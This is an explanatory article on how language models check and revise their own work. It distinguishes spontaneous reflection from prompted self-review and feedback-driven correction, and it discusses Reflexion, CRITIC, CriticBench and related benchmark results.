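# Spontaneous reflection and feedback-driven correction in language models, and how benchmarks try to tell them apart

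## What reflection means and who notices the error

In research on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, "reflection" usually means a model's checking, doubting or revising of its own work. The term covers quite different abilities. A model may change a wrong answer because a test failed, a user objected or someone asked for a second look. It may also backtrack partway through its reasoning without any request or new information from outside. *LR2Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) borrows a wider definition, in which reflection consists of "attentive, critical, exploratory, and iterative self-interactions" with one's thoughts and actions. That definition also does not specify what triggers reflection.

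A language model is a neural network that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to predict how a text goes on. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software around it picks one and appends it, and the model predicts the following token from the lengthened text. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of these single steps:

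p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A language model predicts each token from the text already in its context, whether that text is true or false. Ordinary generation cannot delete a token, so the model corrects itself by writing more.

Early chatbots usually gave the answer first. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek-R1, first writes out its working, called a reasoning trace (or "chain of thought" in many papers). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then justified the answer line by line. A reasoning system interpreted each line, tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on coffee. Those three are candidate answers, meaning answers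 that appear in the trace before the model gives its final one.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its model, describes how such traces can come about. The developers told a first version, R1-Zero, only to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. They rewarded it for correct answers and for keeping to the format, but did not teach it to check its work. Over training, the traces grew longer and accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In a famous trace, the model was partway through an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started over. In the published excerpt, the algebra before the interruption is correct and the text after it repeats the first step, so the excerpt shows the model starting a check but not catching an error.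 According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), "wait" and "alternatively" often mark a reconsideration in the finished model's traces.

### Why a model may build on its own mistake

Every token a model writes stays in the text, so an early mistake becomes part of the input for what it writes next. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime. GPT-4 wrongly said no and gave the factors as 13 × 745, which is 9685. In a separate session, it correctly said that 13 does not divide 9677. Across three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 recognised 87% of such false claims when shown them separately, and ChatGPT recognised 67%.

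Zhang and colleagues propose that the errors start with the first word. GPT-4 opened with "yes" or "no" in about 96% of cases, before doing any of the working, and a coherent continuation then had to justify that word. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the errors sharply, but about 95% of GPT-4's remaining failures contained the same kind of snowballing within the steps, with the model building on an earlier mistake.

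*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured the effect in long factual answers from open models of the Qwen3 family. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to lack support if the previous claim had lacked it. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the figure was 1.71. Because hard topics alone could produce such clusters, Chakrabarti compared claims within answers that contained both supported and unsupported ones. The larger models also invented less, so their errors were rarer but more apt to spread. The measurements also suggest that a model's doubt arises when an error begins but fades quickly. The model's uncertainty, measured as the spread of its next-token probabilities, jumped when an invention began and halved within a single token, while the gap between the model and a stronger reference model took three to five tokens to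 halve.

Reasoning models may be less affected by errors in their own earlier answers. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum over many turns and falsified some of their earlier answers. Ordinary models, including very large ones, did worse at turn 100 when the history contained more false answers. Accuracy held steady for Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on. This may be because their training rewarded completing the task correctly over continuing the text smoothly, or merely because they worked out each turn afresh.

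Often, then, a model has what it needs to reject its own claim and lacks an occasion to use it.

### Who starts the check, and where its information comes from

Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24. It correctly writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, but adds them to get 398 instead of 408. What happens next depends on who, if anyone, starts a check and where the information for that check comes from.

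| | Information from the model alone | Information from outside |
|---|---|---|
| **The model starts the check unasked** | Spontaneous reflection | A tool check that the model starts, such as running a test it wrote |
| **Someone else starts the check** | Prompted self-review | Feedback-driven correction |

If nobody says anything, the model may give 398 as its answer. If it instead goes on to write in its trace that 340 plus 68 is 408, it has engaged in spontaneous reflection, because it began the check without being asked and used only the question and its own text. Such checks count even if rewards during training made them a habit, as they seem to have done in R1-Zero, but not if the model was following a standing instruction to double-check every answer.

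Now suppose the model has answered 398 and the user asks it to review the answer. This is prompted self-review, because the user has asked for a check without giving the model any new information about whether 398 is right.

A user who writes "that is wrong" gives external feedback, and any revision that follows is feedback-driven correction. The message carries only a single bit of information, but the model no longer has to judge whether there is an error. When this feedback comes from a benchmark's answer key, researchers call it oracle feedback, because no answer key is available in real use.

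In the remaining case, the model breaks off, calls a calculator and reads 408. Nobody told it to check, but the number came from outside the model. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), counts code interpreters as external information, along with search engines, answer keys, human comments and stronger models. A test that the model wrote itself is more doubtful as outside evidence. The computer runs it correctly, but if the model has misread the task, the test may contain the same misreading.

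*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts critique (a judgement of whether an answer is right and where it goes wrong) by five origins: the model itself, external tools, peer models, past episodes and parallel lines of search. A model can check its answer to 17 × 24 without outside help by redoing the multiplication. But the survey points out that internal feedback cannot identify information the model never had, such as a date of birth it never learned. These categories describe only where a critique comes from, so someone may still have asked the model to critique itself.

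The word "intrinsic" obscures the same distinction. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses "intrinsic self-correction" for correction without external feedback, although its procedure tells the model to review its answer and then answer again. In the table's terms, this is prompted self-review, and much of the literature has followed the paper's usage. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) gives the model a critic's role and a proposed answer to evaluate. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures "intrinsic reflective thinking" by having a model write several answers independently, criticise each when told to, and combine the results into a better one.

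Other researchers mean nearly the opposite by "intrinsic". *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "intrinsic reflection" for what a model does after a meaningless symbol such as "%" or "#", and "triggered reflection" for what it does after an explicit cue. The small model Qwen2.5-3B averaged about 40% accuracy with the cue and about 30% with the neutral symbols. A result about "intrinsic" correction is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the prompt contained.

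Some experiments are hard to classify as either spontaneous reflection or feedback-driven correction. If a researcher asks for a review only when the answer is wrong, the request itself gives away information from the answer key, however neutral its wording. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) appended "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of two models' traces on olympiad problems, and accuracy improved. The sentence looks like spontaneous reflection, but the experimenters wrote it, so what followed was a response to a prompt.

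### Whose error, at what moment, and which part of the work

The model itself wrote the 398 in the example. Many tests instead present a solution by a student or another model, and a model that can find errors in those solutions may not find them in its own. Zhang and colleagues' result shows that the source of a claim can matter a lot. GPT-4 rejected a claim it had just made in its own answer when it was asked about the claim as a plain question in a fresh session.

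Kamoi and colleagues also distinguish corrections by timing, separating those made after a finished answer from those made during generation, when feedback reaches intermediate steps. In *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) study what they call single-pass self-correction, where the first attempt and its revision belong to one uninterrupted response. They contrast it with methods that need further prompts or outside feedback. A correction made during generation can still be feedback-driven. For example, a second program monitoring the steps might flag the third one, leading the model to revise it before reaching an answer.

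Correcting an error involves detecting it, locating it and repairing it. A model can detect that 398 is wrong without knowing where the error is, because 24 is a multiple of 4, so the product must be one too, and 398 is not. Locating the error means finding that both multiplications are right and the addition is wrong, and repairing it means writing 408. Samanta and colleagues build their method on this division. They have the model name the first faulty step, discard the text from that step on and generate again from what remains. They observe that, given a correct beginning, repair requires only the ability to solve the problem in the first place. Locating the error accurately therefore matters a great deal, because a model that names too late a step keeps the real error and builds on it again.

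Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested error detection and repair separately on school mathematics with three older models. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its 168 wrong solutions as wrong, and repaired 26.8% when told to verify and correct them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10.1% of its 148 and repaired 29.1%. The repair rates were almost equal despite the eightfold difference in detection, probably because a model told to correct a solution often just solves the problem again, and sometimes gets it right without having identified any error. The detection figures need care because Li showed the models only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

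Li also gave each model its own guess at the faulty step. Repairs fell to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and 12.8% for Claude 3 Haiku, which fits the concern about wrong locations. Li writes that the hints hurt all three models, but in the paper's figures DeepSeek-Chat's repairs rose from 5 to 8 out of 30, which is too few cases to draw a conclusion.

Current models, too, can detect an error without repairing it. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of characters stand for words, and tracked the candidate answers through the reasoning traces. Of the traces in which a model explicitly registered a conflict, 32.7% to 66.9% contained no effective revision afterwards, depending on the model. Models also lost 7.7% to 60.2% of the better states they reached as their reasoning continued. The paper treats the traces as behaviour and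 does not assume that the written words match the computation inside the model. The same caution applies to any count of spontaneous reflection, because such counts miss checks that the model does not write down.

### Why the difference matters in use

Outside a benchmark, there is often no answer key and nobody to point out an error. Someone who asks a model for 17 × 24 presumably does not know the product. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that users trust incorrect outputs because the wording is fluent and confident, and a user who trusts an answer will not tell the model it is wrong. High scores under oracle feedback are therefore very weak evidence that a model will correct its errors for such a user.

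Whether models check their work unasked matters even if software can request a review after every answer. The model may then change some right answers to wrong ones. The review also comes after the answer is finished, when dozens of steps in a long calculation may already depend on an error that a check in the trace could have caught on the next line. A model that checks itself in a short test may not do so everywhere, since *Reasoning Shift* found that additional context lowered the share of traces in which models began further self-checks.

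Chen and colleagues ask whether models can "spontaneously engage in the whole reflection process", and no single kind of study fully answers that question. Feedback loops test whether a model can repair an error after an outside signal has flagged it. Critique benchmarks test whether a model can detect an error, and sometimes locate it, when asked. Comparisons with and without feedback show how much of an improvement comes from the outside information. Puzzles that force a solver to guess and backtrack leave the model to start its own checks, but researchers usually score only the final grid. Planted errors show whether a model reacts to an error whose location the experimenters know. Reasoning traces show checks that nobody requested, and training experiments try to make those checks more frequent or more effective.

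## Feedback loops such as Reflexion

In a feedback loop, a model attempts a task, receives a signal that the attempt failed, and tries again. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) add a step between the failure and the retry, in which the model writes an explanation of what went wrong and reads it before the next attempt. They designed the method for agents, meaning language models that work through a task in several steps by issuing commands or calling tools. They describe it as verbal reinforcement. As in ordinary reinforcement learning, where rewards shape a model's behaviour over many trials, the agent improves by trial and error, but its weights stay fixed and only the text in its context changes.

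### How the loop works

Reflexion has three roles: an actor, an evaluator and a self-reflection model. Language models play the actor and write the reflections. The evaluator can be a language model too, but it can also be a hand-written rule, a set of program tests or a comparison with the correct answer. The loop runs as follows:

1. The actor attempts the task and leaves a trajectory, τ₀, which records its thoughts, its actions and the environment's responses.
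2. The evaluator turns the trajectory into a score, r₀ = Mₑ(τ₀), which is often just pass or fail.
3. After a failure, the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections, and writes a new one about what went wrong and what to do instead.
4. The new reflection goes into a memory that holds only the latest one to three.
5. The actor starts the task again with the memory in its context. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out.

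In one published run, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1 and picked up the mug, but then went to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that was not there. The model identified the mistake only after the attempt ended with the line "Status: Fail". It then wrote that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it would go there next time, and the second attempt succeeded.

### Where the error signal comes from

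Shinn and colleagues ran the loop on three kinds of task, with a different evaluator for each.

ALFWorld is a text game of household tasks, such as finding a spatula or chilling a tomato. The game signals only when a task is complete, so the researchers needed another way to detect failing attempts. In one version, a language model judged whether an attempt was failing. In the other, a hand-written rule triggered reflection if the agent got the same response to the same action more than three times in a row, or took more than 30 actions. With the rule, an agent built on GPT-3 solved 130 of the 134 tasks over 12 trials. The baseline agent also got retries, but when the rule fired, the game restarted without the agent writing a reflection. The baseline stopped improving after about six trials and finished some 22 percentage points behind. Extra attempts therefore cannot explain the gap, although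 the researchers' rule determined when the agent reflected.

On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the feedback came from the answer key. After each attempt, a program checked whether the answer exactly matched the reference, and the agent retried only the questions it had got wrong, until it had failed three times in a row. On 100 questions with the relevant passages supplied, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 68% to 80%. When the agent had to search Wikipedia itself, accuracy rose from 39% to 51%. Accuracy could not fall, because the agent never retried a question it had answered correctly. But the answer key alone did not produce the gains, since baseline agents that retried without reflecting solved none of the questions they had failed.

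On HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, the Reflexion agent wrote its own unit tests, which are small programs that check a function's output for given inputs. It kept up to six valid tests and ran them on its solution. When a test failed, the agent wrote a reflection and then rewrote the solution. The loop did not use the benchmark's hidden tests. The agent solved 91.0% of the problems, compared with 80.1% for a single attempt by GPT-4.

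On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 77.1%. Shinn and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that passed incorrect programs. Programs that passed all of the agent's tests were wrong 16.3% of the time on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. But a false pass leaves the program unchanged, so it can limit the gain but can't push accuracy below the baseline. False failures can lower accuracy because they lead the agent to rewrite working code. This happened often on MBPP, where 59% of the programs that failed the agent's tests were correct, compared with 40% on HumanEval.

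### What the written reflection adds

Two experiments in the paper separate the effect of the feedback signal from that of the written explanation. In one, on HotpotQA, Shinn and colleagues compared the full method with an agent that saw the record of its last attempt but wrote no reflection. Both agents retried after their answers failed to match the answer key. The written reflection added 8 percentage points, or eight questions if the test used the same 100, so describing a mistake in words seems to help a model more than rereading it.

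The other experiment removed the tests and the reflection in turn. It used GPT-4 on 50 of the hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust.

| | No written reflection | Written reflection |
|---|---|---|
| **No tests** | 60% | 52% |
| **Self-written tests** | 60% | 68% |

Reflection without tests, which is close to prompted self-review, did worse than a single attempt. Shinn and colleagues explain that the agent could not tell whether its program was already correct, so it kept editing and broke working code. Tests without reflection did not improve on a single attempt either. Each difference in the table is only four problems out of 50, so the directions are more informative than the sizes.

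Later accounts sometimes leave out the role of the tests. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* attributes the 91% on HumanEval to "verbal self-reflection alone", but that agent ran tests in every round, and the Rust experiment suggests that reflection alone would have lowered the score.

Even with a feedback signal, Reflexion does not always improve results. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the researchers stopped after four trials because the agent was not improving and its reflections were unhelpful. StarChat-beta, a weaker open model, solved 26% of HumanEval problems both with and without Reflexion.

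### Checking answers with search engines and interpreters

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) uses outside information that a real user could obtain. After the model answers, it receives a prompt to say what is wrong with its answer. For a factual question, the model then writes a search query, reads a short extract from the top result, states whether the answer is correct and revises it if necessary. It can repeat this for up to three rounds. For a mathematics problem, the model writes a program, and a Python interpreter returns the result or an error message. In the main version, every answer goes through this check, including the correct ones.

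The paper also tests the procedure without tools, which turns it into prompted self-review. Answers to three sets of factual questions were scored by F1, which measures the overlap between the words of an answer and those of the reference. ChatGPT's average rose by 7.7 points with search and by 2.3 when the model had to write its own "evidence" instead. For text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, the average rose by 5.6 points with search and fell by 0.03 without it.

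The interpreter made less difference to ChatGPT's mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, accuracy rose by 5.7 points with the interpreter's output and by 4.5 without it. On TabMWP, where the problems involve tables, accuracy rose by 14 points with the output and 12 without it. Text-davinci-003 gained 2.1 points on GSM8K with the interpreter and lost 1.8 without it. Gou and colleagues conclude that external feedback is crucial to consistent improvement. Their figures support that well for factual questions but only partly for mathematics.

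A third task was to make text less toxic, using scores from Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater. The share of prompts that drew a toxic continuation from ChatGPT fell from 19.2% to 4.0% when the model revised its text with the scores as feedback, but rose to 22.3% when it revised without them. However, the feedback came from the same tool that measured the final results.

### What each kind of experiment can prove

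Kamoi and colleagues sort such experiments by whether the procedure could run in real use, without information that only a benchmark has, and whether the first answer was as good as the available resources allowed. They call an experiment unfair if the revision uses a search engine or a careful prompt that could just as easily have improved the first answer, because some of the apparent correction then only makes up for a weak first answer.

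| Type of experiment | Conditions | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| **Intrinsic** | Strong first answer; same model and no new information for the revision | Whether a model can correct its answers with its own abilities |
| **Fair-asymmetric** | Strong first answer; outside information for the revision | Whether outside information lets a model improve on its best answer |
| **Unfair-asymmetric** | Weak first answer; more resources for the revision | Only whether the final answer beats other methods |
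| **Oracle** | Answer key used during correction | None of these |

Kamoi and colleagues say that researchers who claim self-correction produces better final answers than other methods must compare it with strong baselines that use a similar amount of computation, such as a majority vote over many generated answers. Their checklist also requires researchers to state which question they are testing, keep answer keys out of the feedback loop, and prompt well for the first answer. It recommends measuring the feedback itself, for instance by how accurately it detects errors, because a better final score does not show which stage improved. Under the same checklist, researchers who report that self-correction fails should use strong correction prompts and disclose any useful tools they left out.

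In a survey that mainly covers work up to May 2024, Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that prompting alone let models correct themselves on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, such as listing politicians born in New York, where a model can check each name separately. Models could usually revise well when they had reliable feedback, so Kamoi and colleagues identify producing the feedback as the bottleneck.

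They class Reflexion's HotpotQA experiment as oracle, so its 12-point gain cannot be used to answer any of their questions. They class ALFWorld and the programming tasks as fair-asymmetric, because the feedback comes from a game or an interpreter that could not easily have improved the first attempt. These experiments can show that outside information helps. However, the ALFWorld loop depends on resetting the simulated household after every failure, which is possible in much software but not in a real one.

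CRITIC also counts as fair-asymmetric. Its main version is questionable on factual tasks because the model answers from memory and can use the search engine only when revising. But most of the benefit remained when Gou and colleagues started from answers the model had already written with the help of search. Revision still raised ChatGPT's F1 from 64.8 to 72.2 on AmbigNQ and from 69.8 to 81.8 on TriviaQA, though HotpotQA stayed at about 50.

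The classification does not depend on who starts the check. Even an intrinsic experiment normally tests prompted self-review. In all three of Reflexion's settings, the loop prompts the model to reflect after the evaluator has rejected an attempt. Success shows that a model can find the cause of a failure in a long record, write a usable plan and follow it. The Rust results suggest that the feedback signal alone does not provide these abilities. But a model that never checked its own work unprompted could still do well, because the evaluator would detect its failures. If a model did catch a mistake halfway through its first attempt, the success would count towards the first-attempt score, which does not distinguish it from getting the task right at once.

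Shinn and colleagues disclosed all of this. Their abstract describes the feedback as "external or internally simulated", and they list dependence on the model's self-evaluation, or on hand-written rules, among the method's disadvantages. The problem is that others cite the results as evidence that models notice their own errors.

### Feedback loops in the agents of 2026

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex now run commands, read the output and try again without any added framework. Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, tested whether an instruction to reflect still helps such an agent set up and run engineering simulations. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 completed 106 of 110 fluid-dynamics cases. When the prompt also told it to reflect on its files before starting the solver, it again completed 106.

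The number of times the agent could run the simulation tools mattered far more. It completed 71.8% of cases with at most two runs, 90.0% with five and 96.4% with ten. Shi and Zhang attribute the rise to repairs based on the output, although some complex cases need extra runs even when nothing goes wrong. They suggest the instruction added nothing because the model already rereads and checks its work unasked, which would be spontaneous reflection. However, they did not count such checks, and with only four failures left there was little room to improve.

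Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 compare reflection with plain retries. In *DecompGym* (2026), models design algorithms that split large optimisation problems into smaller ones, and a judge gives reasons for rejecting an attempt. Of 972 pairings of a model with a problem, 119 failed on the first attempt. One retry with reflection solved 94 of these, and one fresh attempt solved 67. After ten attempts, the totals were almost equal, with 970 pairings solved with reflection and 963 without. Reflection helped most when the feedback identified the defect. For most of its failures, GPT-6 Luna was told only that its result had missed the target. Within three attempts, it solved 75 of 81 problems with reflection and 76 without.

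*VRL-Bench* (2026) gave agents six attempts at tasks on web pages. Reflexion beat retries without memory in four of six combinations of model and environment and did worse in the other two. Its largest gain, 16 points, was for GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop, where the original Reflexion agent had made no progress. The type of task also seems to matter. *R³L* (2026) uses reflection and retries to train models. Its 7-billion-parameter model's retries beat its first attempts 73.9% of the time on ALFWorld but only 36.5% on WebShop.

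Even exact feedback may do little for an agent that has misunderstood the problem. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, tested an agent on puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. The agent writes a program for the rule and runs it on the example pairs, so a mismatch shows exactly where the program fails. This feedback is realistic because the examples are part of the puzzle. Yet removing the revision step lowered the score by only 0.75 points, from 57.5%. The agent could revise only once, and only if its program had solved at least half of the examples, but Moghe and Chin also saw it patching programs built on the wrong idea. When they let the agent go back and look for new patterns, the score rose to 67.25%, at about two and a half times the cost.

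In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) train an agent to recover from errors by itself and to respond when a user corrects it. To teach unaided recovery, they take a failed run, rewind the environment to just before the first mistake and give the model a hint. They keep the continuations that complete the task and delete the hint from the stored examples. In other examples, the model restarts the whole task with a hint, which they also delete. To teach the response to correction, they have a simulated user point out the problem. They keep that message in the training text because an agent in real use would see such messages too.

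On a version of the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench with faulty tools and confusing users, the full method scored 45.9. It scored 43.0 without the user corrections and 41.3 without the examples of self-recovery from a mistake. The 1.7-point difference between these two scores is small, but it suggests that practice in following corrections cannot fully replace practice in recovering alone.

Dong and colleagues also compared Reflexion with its base model, Qwen3-8B. Averaged over five benchmarks, Reflexion scored 44.7 and the base model 40.2. But on VitaBench, which has the longest tasks, including deliveries and travel bookings, Reflexion scored only 6.8 and the base model 11.4. They point out that the model that failed also writes the critique. If a tool has returned false information in the correct format, nothing in the context contradicts the failed plan, and the critique tends to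 repeat that plan. They did not test this explanation separately, and most of their baseline figures come from earlier papers, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

False but well-formed tool results bring these tests closer to spontaneous reflection. A timeout or a "not found" message signals that something has gone wrong, but a plausible, misleading result does not, so the agent has to notice the problem itself. On a benchmark with both kinds of fault, as well as confusing user requests, the trained agent went off course in 28.5% of runs and the base model in 56.1%. Among the tool faults, the trained agent clearly beat both the base model and a rival trained agent only on misleading and incomplete results. It received no error message in those cases, but the false information came from a tool, so they do not show whether the agent would have noticed a mistake in its own reasoning.

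## Critique benchmarks such as CriticBench

Reflexion and CRITIC give a model external feedback and measure what it does with it. Critique benchmarks test the model's judgement without that feedback. The model reads a question and a finished answer, then decides whether the answer is right. *CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) also has models correct the answers and solve the same questions from scratch, so their abilities to critique, correct and solve can be compared.

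### How CriticBench works

Lin and colleagues took questions from 15 existing datasets in five domains: mathematics, commonsense, symbolic reasoning (working out dates, for example), code, and algorithmic tasks such as counting objects in a list. Eight models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Vicuna families answered them. The researchers discarded answers without usable reasoning, kept 3,825 of the rest and labelled each one right or wrong. A program compared each answer with the reference, GPT-4 also judged it, and people settled disagreements. In a problem about machines that make yo-yos, one model picked the correct option, 36 minutes, although its working had led to 120. The program accepted the answer, but GPT-4 and the human reviewer rejected it.

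Seventeen models then took three tests. For generation, they answered the questions themselves. For critique, they judged the stored answers. For correction, they received a stored answer with their own critique of it and wrote a new answer.

Generation and correction scores are the percentage of right answers. The critique score is F1, which here combines precision (P), the share of flagged answers that really are wrong, with recall (R), the share of wrong answers that the model flags:

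F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Suppose 50 of 100 stored answers are wrong, and a model flags 40 as wrong, 30 of them correctly. Its precision is 30/40, or 0.75, and its recall is 30/50, or 0.6. F1 is then 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / 1.35 = 0.67, or 67 on the benchmark's scale. But a model that flagged all 100 answers without reading them would also score 67, because its precision would be 0.5 and its recall 1.

In CriticBench, 51.6% of the stored answers are wrong. Flagging a random half of all the answers as wrong gives an F1 of 50.8, which Lin and colleagues use as their baseline. Flagging every answer would give 68.1. With worked examples in the prompt, only GPT-4 scored above 68.1.

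| Model | Answering from scratch | Critique (F1) | Correcting all stored answers | Correcting only the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | 74.3 | 86.0 | 70.0 | 74.8 |
| **GPT-3.5** | 62.7 | 59.9 | 51.2 | 61.2 |
| **Mixtral 8×7B Instruct** | 60.0 | 53.7 | 51.3 | 56.4 |
| **Llama 2 70B Chat** | 51.5 | 59.9 | 44.8 | 55.7 |

These figures date from early 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. The wording of the prompt could also change the results a lot. Without worked examples, Vicuna-13B flagged 22% of the answers when asked only for a verdict, but 4.8% when also asked for an analysis.

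### Correcting an answer or starting again

GPT-4's corrections raised the accuracy of the stored answers from 48.4% to 70.0%. GPT-4 answered 74.3% of the questions correctly without seeing a stored answer, so discarding the stored answers and asking it the questions directly would have worked better than having it correct them.

In the last column of the table, which uses oracle feedback, the researchers kept the right answers and sent only the wrong ones for correction. GPT-4 repaired about 51% of the wrong answers, which brought the total to 74.8%. This half-point lead over answering every question from scratch does not show that correcting works better, because the from-scratch score did not benefit from oracle feedback. If GPT-4 had solved only the wrongly answered questions from scratch, all the right answers would have been kept, including some to questions it could not solve itself.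 The total would then have been at least 74.3%, and probably higher.

GPT-3.5 scored lower with the oracle's help than it did from scratch, so the wrong answers apparently misled it. Lin and colleagues say this happened to all the stronger models, from Llama 2 70B up to GPT-4, but their table shows it for four of the six. The exceptions are GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat.

### Judging an answer or solving the problem again

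A model checking a solution that gives 17 × 24 as 398 can reject it by finding the faulty addition in the working, or by ignoring the working and calculating 408 itself. CriticBench gives the same credit for both, so its critique scores mix the ability to judge reasoning with the ability to solve the problem. Lin and colleagues found that critique scores rose roughly in line with generation scores, as they would if models often checked answers by solving the problem themselves.

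The algorithmic tasks show that models do not always critique an answer by solving the task again and comparing the results, even when it would help. GPT-4 solved 94.7% of these tasks, but its critique F1 was only 63.5. By those figures, this method would have raised its F1 above 90. Critique scores therefore do not show which method a model used, and the mix of methods probably varies between domains.

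Solving the problem again is a legitimate and sometimes necessary way to check an answer. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a detector that looks for false equations in mathematical reasoning traces. The detector could not catch most failures, because 67.1% of the failed traces contained no false equation. A model can do every calculation correctly and still fail because it misread the question or chose the wrong plan.

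Critique scores are a weak guide to spontaneous reflection because a model can critique a finished answer by comparing it with a new one. Partway through a trace, there is no finished answer to compare. The model has to flag a particular step or the whole plan as possibly wrong, which CriticBench doesn't require.

### A test for graders and reviewers

CriticBench's prompt also limits what the benchmark can show about spontaneous reflection, because it tells the model to judge every answer. The model never has to think of checking, which is the step GPT-4 missed when it let its own false claims stand in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The prompt suits the benchmark's practical use, which is to test models as graders and reviewers, since a grader always knows that its job is to judge.

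The benchmark gives the model finished answers to critique, so it cannot test whether a model would catch an error before building on it. People who mark homework or review code usually receive finished work too.

Most of the errors a model is asked to judge come from other models, but one version of the prompt tells it to review "your previous answer" even though it usually didn't write that answer. Using errors from many sources tests a grader better, because a grader that recognised only its own kind of mistake would be of little use. Lin and colleagues also found that weaker models' answers were easier to judge, perhaps because their mistakes are more obvious. A grader's score on weak answers may therefore overstate how well it would do on strong ones.

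A grader can mark an answer accurately by solving the problem again. If it also has to explain the mistake to a student or another program, the mark alone does not show whether the explanation is right.

### Two other benchmarks called CriticBench

Two other groups have used the name CriticBench, so a citation of "CriticBench" does not always refer to Lin and colleagues' benchmark. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced one built from about 3,000 answers by Google's PaLM 2 models to questions on school mathematics, Python programming and common misconceptions. Luo and colleagues chose persuasive wrong answers, such as the wrong answer a model gave most often, and scored only each critique's verdict.

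Luo and colleagues could measure self-critique because PaLM 2 models both wrote and critiqued the answers. Larger models were better at judging their own answers in mathematics, but models of every size performed close to chance on the questions about misconceptions. The researchers suggest that a model can catch a calculation error on a second look, but that a false belief that led it to a wrong answer will also lead it to approve that answer.

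The verdicts also served as a filter. A model wrote 64 answers to a mathematics problem, discarded those it judged wrong and took a majority vote among the rest. The filter was used only on questions where the model seemed uncertain. It raised PaLM 2's accuracy from 91.3% with a plain majority vote to 92.7%, and GPT-4's from 95.8% to 96.2%. Critique can thus be useful without rewriting the answers, although the filter needs extra model calls.

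Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) renamed their benchmark *CriticEval*. It covers nine tasks, including translation, summarising, mathematics and code, with answers from many models. It also grades the text of each critique by having GPT-4 compare it with a reference critique that people have checked and revised.

One of their experiments measured how much a critique helps with correction. Averaged over the models tested, 43.7% of corrections in mathematics and programming passed when the model received the human-checked critique, compared with 14.4% with no critique and 13.0% with the model's own. The 43.7% partly reflects oracle feedback, because GPT-4 had the correct answers when it drafted those critiques. On the other tasks, models' own critiques helped slightly, raising the average quality score from 5.16 to 5.48 out of 10.

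### Scoring a critique by the correction it produces

A model can correctly judge whether an answer is right and still critique it badly. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B critique answers to 100 mathematics problems from Lin and colleagues' CriticBench, and graduate students checked the critiques. In 26% of cases, the verdict was right but the critique was poor, for instance because it placed the error in the wrong step.

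RealCritic therefore gives a critique credit only if the correction it leads to has the right final answer. The model goes through a solution step by step, names the first error and writes a corrected solution. The eight tasks cover mathematics and multiple-choice science questions. In one version, the model critiques other models' solutions, about half of which are wrong. In the other, it critiques a solution it has just written.

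Five of the six models scored lower after reviewing their own solutions, by an average of 1.8 to 5.1 percentage points. The sixth, the reasoning model o1-mini, gained 3.3 points, which Tang and colleagues describe as a strong ability to improve its own work. However, its largest gains came on tasks where its first answers were unusually poor. On ARC, a set of school science questions, its score rose from 68.1% to 87.5%, but every other model had scored above 86% on the first attempt. On two other multiple-choice sets, o1-mini lost 23 and 28 points. Swings of this size may be due as much to the prompt or the answer format as to reflection.

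The prompt also labels every solution a "student solution", even when the model wrote it. This label could raise the scores, since models correct a user's error more readily than their own.

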